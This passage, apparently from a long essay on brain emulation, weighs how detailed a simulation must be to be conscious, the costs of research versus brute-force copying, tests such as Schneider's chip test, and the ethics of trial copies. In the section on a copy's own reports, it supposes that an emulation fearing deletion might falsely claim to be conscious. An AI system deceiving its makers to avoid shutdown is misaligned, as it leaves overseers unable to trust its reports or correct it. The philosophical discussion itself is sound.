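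The detailed version needed much more computing but did hardly any better on the main tests. When the input was moving stripes, each class of neuron in both versions fired at about the same rate as in living mice and had a similar preference for particular directions.

This supports level 4, but less strongly than it first seems. The team adjusted the synapse strengths in each version to make the activity realistic, so some of the agreement comes from tuning. The tests also compared averages over whole classes of neurons, and two circuits can have the same averages while their individual neurons behave quite differently. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes an earlier Allen Institute model of 45,000 neurons that was simplified even more drastically. The simplified version still gave satisfactory results on many measurements, but its numbers matched experiments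 less closely.

Unlike the detailed version, the simple version also can't reproduce the electric fields that neurons create in the tissue around them. Calculating those fields requires knowing where on each neuron the currents flow, and a point neuron represents the whole cell as a single point. For most purposes this doesn't matter, but a builder who thinks experience might depend on the brain's electric fields couldn't use point neurons, however well their firing rates matched.

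Modelers can simplify further by leaving out individual neurons. The software's developers built a network of 12,500 neurons in three versions: one with up to 264 compartments per neuron, one with point neurons, and one with just a population of excitatory cells, a population of inhibitory cells and an outside input. After some adjustment, all three produced waves of activity about 20 times a second. If consciousness depended only on rhythms like this, the third version might be enough, and it would take very little computing power to run. But it reduces all 15.6 million connections among the neurons to a few numbers, so it has nowhere to store what a particular animal had learned.

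The Allen Institute is trying to make it easier to move between levels of detail. *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks* (2025) describes fitting simple point-neuron models to thousands of mouse and human cells whose shapes and gene activity researchers have also measured. It proposes a way to convert a network of point neurons into a detailed one. A builder could then start with the simple network and add detail where that failed.

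### Letting the task fill in missing measurements

Each model so far has simplified something researchers had already described in detail, but knowing what a circuit is for can also help when they haven't measured its parts. The best example comes from the fruit fly's visual system. For *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) knew the wiring of 64 types of neuron that help the fly detect motion, but not how strong the synapses were or how quickly the cells responded.

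The fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, once for each point in the image. The team therefore assumed that all neurons of one type share the same settings, which left only 734 unknown numbers in a network of more than 45,000 neurons. They used standard machine learning methods to adjust those numbers on film clips until the network could detect which way things were moving. They never trained it on recordings of a fly's neural activity.

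The team then compared the model's neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies, and the two largely agreed. For example, the model correctly predicted that the cells called T4 and T5 respond to motion in particular directions, though the team hadn't specified which cells should do this. The method works because very few of the many ways to compute motion use this wiring. The team repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and didn't always get the same solution, so the wiring and the task didn't rule out every wrong solution.

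This improves on Shiu's fly model, which gives every neuron the same rule, but it depends on biologists already knowing what the motion circuit was for, and on the circuit's repetition, which kept the number of unknowns small. The synapses that store a person's memories, such as their first day at school, don't repeat hundreds of times, and no task that everyone can do would reveal how strong those synapses are. Knowing a circuit's function can replace measurements of what its cell types have in common, but a builder would still have to measure what makes one person different from another.

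To train a model to be conscious in the same way, a builder would need to measure how far the model is from having an experience, and nobody knows how to calculate that. Lappalainen's team could measure their network's error because they knew the true motion in each film clip. A builder could train a model to have a workspace or to monitor its own attention, but she would then be relying on a theory of consciousness to choose that target.

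### Learning from recordings alone

Some models also leave out the wiring. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to video. They recorded a total of about 900 minutes of activity from eight mice watching film clips. The network predicted each neuron's activity from the video and from measurements of the mouse's eyes and running speed. Most of the network was shared between the mice, and a small part was specific to each neuron. To model a new mouse, the team kept the shared part and fitted the neuron-specific part to a fairly short recording.

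The model predicted responses well for new clips of natural film, the kind of stimulus it was trained on. It also did well on kinds of image it had never seen, such as moving dots and noise patterns. This is a much harder test, because a model that had only memorised the look of natural film would fail it. The part of the model fitted to each neuron could also be used to predict that neuron's anatomical type, although the training used no anatomical data.

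"New" has a fairly narrow meaning here, though, because every test involved a mouse watching a screen with its head held still. The recordings provide little evidence of how the same neurons would respond if the mouse were hungry, or a month older and better trained.

This is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. The model's neurons are outputs that don't affect one another. Silencing a group of neurons in a real mouse changes their neighbours' activity, but deleting the same neurons from the model leaves its predictions for all the others unchanged. The Allen Institute's point-neuron model is much less flexible in what it can predict, but an experimenter can silence a class of cells in it and watch the effects spread to other layers.

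In *A theory of neural emulators*, Catalin Mitelut defends the most ambitious version of learning from recordings. He conjectures that a model trained only to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour could eventually have the animal's conscious states, whatever the model's internal design. He calls such models emulators, but most of them would count as simulations here. He calculates that recording 128 small brain regions in each of 15 rodents, a thousand times a second for two years, would give about 100 trillion data points, roughly as many as he estimates were used to train GPT-4.

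Mitelut's main evidence is that when surgeons stimulate the brain with electricity, patients report images, emotions or even an urge to move. He infers that a conscious state depends on the pattern of activity and not on how the brain reached it, so a model that produced the pattern in a completely different way could have the experience too. But in these operations the electrode only starts the process, and the patient's own neurons, with all their usual connections, produce the activity that follows. The experiments show that an experience can occur without its usual cause, but not that it can occur without a brain's internal workings. They therefore don't support the claim that a model with the right sequence of numbers and none of the connections could have the experience.

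### Programs built from theories of consciousness

Researchers have also written programs that carry out the operations a theory of consciousness describes. Most are small and need little computing power because they contain little else.

In *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data during conscious perception*, Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux (2003) simulated a global workspace to explain the attentional blink. People who watch a rapid stream of letters for two targets and notice the first often miss the second if it comes a few tenths of a second later. In the model, separate groups of spiking neurons first process each target. They pass signals up to higher areas, where neurons have long-distance connections and those responding to one target inhibit those responding to the other, so only one target can sustain activity there at a time. A second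 target that arrives too soon still activates the early areas, but the activity fades before it can spread.

The model reproduced the timing of the blink and several features of recorded brain activity. It also predicted that people would either see the second target clearly or miss it altogether, because activity in the model either spread widely or died out. When volunteers rated the target's visibility on a sliding scale, most ratings fell near one end or the other.

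Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested a different theory with a simple video game. A program had to catch a falling ball with a paddle. Its view of the screen was full of visual noise except inside a small movable window, which stood for attention. In one condition the program also received a simple map of the window's position, which was its attention schema. With the map, it learned to keep the window on the ball and catch the ball. Its performance collapsed when the researchers later removed the map, and a program that never had the map struggled to learn the game.

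Both experiments tested whether a mechanism performs the function proposed in its theory. The first showed that competition for a workspace can explain a pattern in what people report seeing, and the second showed that a model of attention helps to control attention. Neither team tested whether the program experienced anything, and it is hard to see how they could have. The volunteers could say whether they had seen a letter, but the workspace model counted as "seeing" one when activity in its higher areas passed a certain point, a definition the researchers took from the theory.

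These programs are awkward for supporters of the theories. If consciousness takes only a limited workspace with a broadcast, a simulation of a few thousand neurons may already be conscious, and so may a program that catches balls with the help of a small map. Supporters can accept this, as Tononi accepts that a large grid could be conscious under his theory. Otherwise, they have to say what is missing, which might be more processes competing for the workspace or a richer model of the system itself. Those are reasonable answers, but they add to the list of necessary operations, and nobody knows the full list, which a builder would need to make a conscious model that used little computing power.

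### The woman who kept a diary

Even if someone solved that problem and built an inexpensive program that everyone agreed was conscious, it wouldn't be any particular person. The easiest way to give it a person's character would be to train it on things the person had said and written. But like the language model trained on a diary, it would then invent an answer when asked about a childhood event the person never mentioned.

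Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this failure to how little information a diary holds. It is a very small sample of what a brain contains, and it can't determine the state of the writer's brain. If she wrote 300 words a day for 60 years, the diary would come to about 6.6 million words, or roughly 40 megabytes. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, 170 trillion synapses hold 170 terabytes, about four million times as much. Much of that has nothing to do with her memories, and a good model could fill in a good deal from what people like her usually do, but those details would be typical of such people rather than specific to her.

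A better model would not help with the childhood event either. Two women could write identical diaries even if one of them had fallen through the ice on a pond when she was seven and never told anyone. A model trained on the diary would be the same for both women, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. The error could go unnoticed for years, because the people who knew her would check the model against what she had told them.

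More data, such as letters, videos and recordings of her brain, would rule out some of the people she might have been. But brain recordings could miss a memory just as the diary could. If she never thought about the pond while she was being recorded, the memory would leave little or no trace in the data. If memories are stored in synapses, hers would hold this one whether or not she was thinking about it, and a builder would have to scan them to find it.

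## Is it cheaper to find the operations first or to emulate first?

Research into which operations produce consciousness would also cost money, and it might fail. A builder who wants a conscious upload can pay for a detailed brute-force copy now, or pay for the research first and hope to build something cheaper. We can use simple algebra to work out how much the research is worth to her.

### The break-even point

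Let *B* be the cost of a brute-force copy, *K* the cost of the research, *T* the cost of a targeted model, and *p* the probability that the research succeeds. If it succeeds, she pays *K* + *T*. If it fails, she has spent *K* and still has to pay *B*. On average, doing the research first costs

*K* + *pT* + (1 − *p*)*B*

This is less than *B* when

*K* < *p*(*B* − *T*)

So she should spend no more on research than the saving it would bring, multiplied by the chance of getting that saving.

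Schons estimates that a human emulation would need 20,000 GPUs, which would cost about $350 million a year at $2 per GPU per hour. Suppose, for illustration, that a targeted model needs a tenth of the computing power and the research has a 20% chance of success. A copy of a particular person needs the same scan either way, so the price of the scan cancels out of *B* − *T*.

| | One upload, run for a year | 1,000 uploads, run for 20 years |
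|---|---|---|
| Running cost, brute force | $350 million | $7 trillion |
| Running cost, targeted model | $35 million | $700 billion |
| Saving (*B* − *T*) | $315 million | $6.3 trillion |
| Most worth spending on research | $63 million | $1.26 trillion |

The research budget for one upload is only about six times what a single zebrafish dataset has cost so far, but for a thousand uploads it exceeds the budget of any scientific project in history.

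The figures in the second column are too high, because computers get cheaper. In the slower of the 2008 roadmap's price trends, the cost of computing falls tenfold every 6.4 years. At that rate, 20 years of computing costs only about 2.8 times as much as one year at the starting price, and the most worth spending on research drops to about $175 billion. Slow research is worth even less, because computing keeps getting cheaper while it is under way. If the uploads start 6.4 years after the research does, the limit drops to $17.5 billion.

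If reproducing a person's behaviour or memories requires all the detail of the brute-force copy, *T* equals *B* and the research saves nothing. If consciousness needs finer detail than the builder had planned, *T* is larger than *B*. This counts as a loss in the formula only on the assumption that the brute-force copy would have been conscious.

### What would uploading be waiting for?

A cheaper model is worth most if computing power is what holds uploading back. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely that is. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each result comes up. Sandberg assumed that emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. For each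 run, the program drew:

- a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology (level 5) and usually within about one level of it
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future for computer prices, from an S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of past data, so that progress eventually levels off
- a date within the next 30 years for the start of serious work on scanning, which then takes about ten years, give or take ten
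- a date for the neuroscience, counted from the same start but with a much wider spread of 30 years

The first emulation becomes possible when the hardware, the scanning and the neuroscience are all ready. In 20% of 100,000 runs, computers never became powerful enough. In the rest, the median date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

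The order of arrival is less reliable than it appears from those percentages. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, the median moved only to 2059, but neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51%, and hardware fell to 32%. When he replaced the S-curve with a steady exponential trend, the median moved to 2115 and hardware was usually the last to arrive. Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses, and that nobody can say how long an open-ended problem like interpreting a scan will take until they have made substantial progress on it.

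The dates are now mainly of historical interest. Schons, writing in 2026, puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s but says it could easily come 20 to 50 years later. The top of that range is well beyond Sandberg's median. Schons expects AI to speed up only parts of the work, because much of it involves handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done.

Schons and Sandberg disagree more about what the field lacks. Schons thinks the main problem is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters, and that hardware speed matters less. This is partly because he assumes simpler neurons, so his human emulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, while level 5, the centre of Sandberg's range, needs 10²². Sandberg also treated scanning as ordinary engineering, on a timescale like the Human Genome Project's, and set no limit on its cost. Imaging one human brain is now estimated to cost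 $40 billion to $800 billion, so his 8% for scanning looks too low.

If hardware arrives last, a targeted model could bring uploading forward by years. It could also reduce electricity costs, which Sandberg left out when estimating his dates, even though emulation needed more power than the world generates in some runs of his model. If neuroscience or scanning arrives last, computing will already be cheap. In a quarter of those runs, $1 million was enough to run several billion emulations, at a small fraction of a cent each, so reducing the cost further wouldn't justify funding research into consciousness.

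### Build the detailed copy first, then simplify

The builder could also emulate first and use the emulation to do the research. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest making a "gold standard" model at the finest level of detail possible, then finding out how far a simpler model can depart from it before anything noticeable changes. They also expect early emulations to need more detail than later ones, because the first builders won't have the experience or test systems to know what they can leave out.

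In the experiment, researchers would save the state of the detailed model, make two copies, and remove one mechanism from the second. They would then give both copies the same inputs and compare their activity and behaviour. Because brain activity is chaotic, the copies will drift apart even if the missing mechanism was useless, so the researchers would also need to run two complete copies with slightly different random noise to see how much drift is normal. Nobody can do this with a living brain, because it can't be returned to exactly the same state.

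The chemistry of synapses is an obvious place to look for ways to reduce computation. Sandberg and Bostrom report that scientists have linked about 200 chemicals to changes in synapses, but that many of them may be parallel ways of doing a few jobs, such as starting a change and making it last. Models of single neurons have already been simplified. In 2003, Eugene Izhikevich worked out a much shorter set of equations for a neuron's electrical activity, which he could do because he had the full standard equations to start from. The shorter set reproduces about as many firing patterns, but takes 13 operations per simulated millisecond instead of 1,200.

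With this order the builder has to pay *B* at least once, so only later uploads can be cheaper. Even one gold standard is out of reach for a human brain, because El Capitan would need about 68 days to simulate one second at level 6 and couldn't fit the model in its memory. If computing requirements grow in proportion to the number of synapses, a level 6 fruit fly would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than a third of what El Capitan can do. The first gold standards will therefore probably be insects, and researchers may not be able to leave out of a person everything they can safely leave out of a fly.

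Someone also has to decide what counts as a noticeable change. Linssen and Koene (2025) propose a large set of tests in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. Some would compare patterns of firing, such as how often neurons fire and how synchronized they are. Others would be ordinary psychological tests of memory, planning, language and attention, and questions about the person's life. The copy should match the original rather than score well, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

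Linssen and Koene warn that small effects add up. Researchers have found hundreds of genetic variants associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect. Similarly, a copy might pass every test after losing any one mechanism but fail badly after losing ten. With 50 mechanisms, there are 50 single removals and 1,225 pairs to test, but about 10¹⁵ possible combinations. Researchers could never test them all, so they would still need some understanding of which mechanisms affect each other.

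### What removing detail can't show

Suppose the researchers remove the brain's electric fields from an emulation, and it still says that the sunset is beautiful. The experiment can't show whether experience depends on electric fields. Perhaps it does, and the emulation now feels nothing but keeps talking because speech depends only on which neurons fire.

The opposite result is also ambiguous. If the copy says the colours have gone, it may have lost the experience of colour, or it may just have lost the ability to process colour and report on it. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brain-injured patients, but they can at least assume that the patient was conscious before the injury. Researchers studying an emulation are also trying to find out whether the complete version was ever conscious.

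Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons helps only when the simplified copy keeps the original's fine-grained functional organisation. It doesn't cover simplifications that change this organisation and keep only the behaviour, such as replacing the visual cortex with ordinary image-recognition software, and these might save the most.

### The chip test

*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes the philosopher's chip test, which relies on introspection. Surgeons temporarily suppress a small part of your brain and have a silicon chip take over its function. You then check whether your experience is as vivid as before. Unless you report a loss, they move on to the next part, until your whole brain is silicon. If you reach the end without noticing any loss, Schneider would take that as good evidence that the chips support consciousness.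 Stopping early would prove less, because the surgeons might have connected a chip badly.

This resembles Chalmers's thought experiment, but Chalmers stipulates that each chip does exactly what the neuron did, so the person could never report a difference. Schneider thinks real chips will always differ from neurons at a small enough scale, so a replacement could go wrong and the person could notice.

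Schneider wouldn't trust someone with an entirely silicon brain who claimed to be conscious, because an unconscious copy would say the same thing. She would trust people who have had one small part replaced. Udell and Schwitzgebel object that she has no good reason to trust people during the process if she doesn't trust them at the end of it. They imagine that the brain has a module for introspection, which sends queries to other regions and uses the replies to determine what you are experiencing. One of those regions normally produces the feeling of thirst. If surgeons replace it with a well-made chip, the module still gets the usual reply, so you would conclude that you still feel thirsty whether or not the chip produces that feeling.

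Assuming that genuine introspection is never wrong doesn't help, because an unconscious silicon brain would then only be doing something that looks like introspection from outside, and you couldn't tell at which step genuine introspection had stopped. If introspection can be wrong, it might go wrong at any step, and people often miss a change that happens slowly. The test has what Udell and Schwitzgebel call an "audience problem": people who think silicon can be conscious don't need it, and people who doubt that shouldn't be convinced by the result.

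Their objection is decisive if the chip sends exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, because then the test can't fail, whatever happens to your experience. It is less decisive for imperfect chips. If experience and normal signalling both depend on some detail inside neurons that the chip leaves out, the signals would be slightly wrong too, and you might well notice. Udell and Schwitzgebel accept that the test could be similarly useful to someone who thinks a certain intermediate level of organisation matters, such as a supporter of integrated information theory. Replacing the brain gradually could reveal a difference in organisation that would be hard to see from outside if the whole brain were copied at once.

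### What are a copy's own reports worth?

The value of any report depends on how likely you would be to hear it if it were false. In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if conscious ÷ chance of the report if not)

Suppose you think an emulation is 50% likely to be conscious, and it tells you that it is. If 99% of conscious emulations would say this and 98% of unconscious ones would too, your estimate should rise to only 50.25%. If only 1% of unconscious emulations would say it, your estimate should rise to 99%. Very accurate emulations belong to the first case, because an accurate emulation will say whatever the original person would have said, whether or not it is conscious. Functionalists can reply that an accurate emulation without experience is impossible, but then their confidence comes from functionalism, and the emulation's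 statement adds nothing to it.

Schneider and Edwin Turner have another test, for artificial intelligence, that tries to get round this. They would keep a machine from learning what people say about consciousness, then see whether it could make sense of ideas like swapping bodies or surviving death. An upload can't take this test because it remembers a lifetime of films and conversations about these ideas. Researchers could raise a generic emulation without that exposure, but it would still have the circuits that lead people to talk about souls, so it might say the same things whether or not it was conscious.

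A copy's reports are much better evidence about faults. If it says that food tastes of nothing or that it can't picture its mother's face, something in the model is probably wrong, and its makers can compare the model with a more detailed version. But the copy may have reasons to mislead them. For example, if it expected them to delete it for seeming unconscious, it would have a strong reason to say it was conscious. Linssen and Koene note that people taking psychological tests sometimes exaggerate, get defensive or answer carelessly, and that a well-designed test can catch some of this.

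The makers could also trace what caused the words. If "I'm in pain" came from a trained interface, like the one that made the digital sphinx walk, it would be very little evidence about the brain model behind it. If it came from the same circuits that would have produced it in the original person, a functionalist should take it seriously, though a biological naturalist could remain unconvinced.

### Trial copies that might suffer

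*B* and *K* don't include the harm this testing might do to the emulations. Removing 50 mechanisms one at a time and in pairs would mean creating 1,275 impaired copies, each of which might be conscious, and some faults would be terrible to live with. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably be a severely confused mind. Linssen and Koene add that crude emulations might have mental disorders that don't exist in nature.

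In *Ethics of brain emulations* (*Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, 2014), Sandberg proposes judging how we treat virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, he advises assuming that an emulation may have whatever mental life the original had, and acting accordingly. Hurting a virtual mouse would then be as wrong as hurting a real one in a laboratory. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer, so researchers should be "better safe than sorry". They might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the pain system.

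This precaution is sensible for many experiments, and virtual painkillers might cost very little. But it conflicts with the plan to build a gold standard. A model without a pain system is no longer a complete copy of the brain, and painkillers change the activity researchers want to measure. If researchers follow the precaution strictly, they can't find out which details pain depends on. They could reduce the harm by testing isolated tissue before whole brains, and insects before mice, but some effects will appear only in a complete animal.

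The precaution could also become very expensive. Sandberg himself points out, in a passage MercatorNet quotes, that if we may not switch off a sick person, we may not switch off a damaged emulation of one either. A laboratory could end up with many emulated "patients" to look after, and if they feel nothing, their care is wasted. Chandaria and colleagues likewise argue that treating unconscious AI systems as conscious could take resources away from people and animals who can suffer. They think the opposite mistake may be worse, though, because software can be copied and run fast, which could multiply suffering enormously.

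Some philosophers want to stop well before this point. Chomanski (2022) reports in *Sims and Vulnerability* that Thomas Metzinger would ban research aimed at artificial consciousness, because engineers could cause suffering by mistake and never find out. John Basl prefers more modest safeguards. Chomanski argues that even a copy that never suffered would be extremely vulnerable, because anyone with access to the computer could erase it, alter it or secretly duplicate it. Small children are vulnerable too, but they grow up, while a copy with an adult's mind might stay vulnerable for as long as it existed. It also couldn't have agreed to this before it was made. He concludes that whether it is acceptable to make one depends on what stops other people from abusing their power over it.

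### Cheap copies that might feel nothing

A targeted model carries the opposite risk, because a builder who trusts the wrong theory may leave out the operations that produce experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel say that many people would reasonably regard becoming such a copy as a form of suicide. In most versions of the plan, scanning destroys the brain, so the customer couldn't reverse her decision, and the copy would still tell her family that the procedure had succeeded.

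The break-even formula leaves this out, because it assumes that research either succeeds or visibly fails. Let *e* be the probability that the researchers reach a wrong answer and the builder believes it, and let *L* be the loss when a copy feels nothing. Researching first is then cheaper when

*K* < (*p* + *e*)(*B* − *T*) − *eL*

If *L* is zero, a wrong answer saves as much money as a right one, because the model costs the same to run. In the example of one upload run for a year, with *e* at 5%, the right-hand side is about $79 million when *L* is zero and falls to zero when *L* reaches about $1.6 billion. Governments and courts usually value one life at far less than that, so a company that considered only money would accept the risk.

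But the customers would bear that risk, not the company. Linssen and Koene expect firms to sell emulations at different levels of quality and price, and worry that people who could afford only the cheapest would be left with impaired minds. If the cheapest models were also the most likely to lack experience, the poorest customers would face the greatest chance of dying when they were emulated, and no complaint from the copies would reveal it.

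A careful laboratory that didn't know whether a copy would be conscious would guard against both possibilities. It would treat a trial copy as though it could suffer, and it would refuse to destroy a healthy person's brain to make one, in case the copy felt nothing. The second precaution matters much less for someone who is about to die anyway, because that person would lose little if the copy were unconscious and would have more to fear from a conscious copy that had gone wrong.
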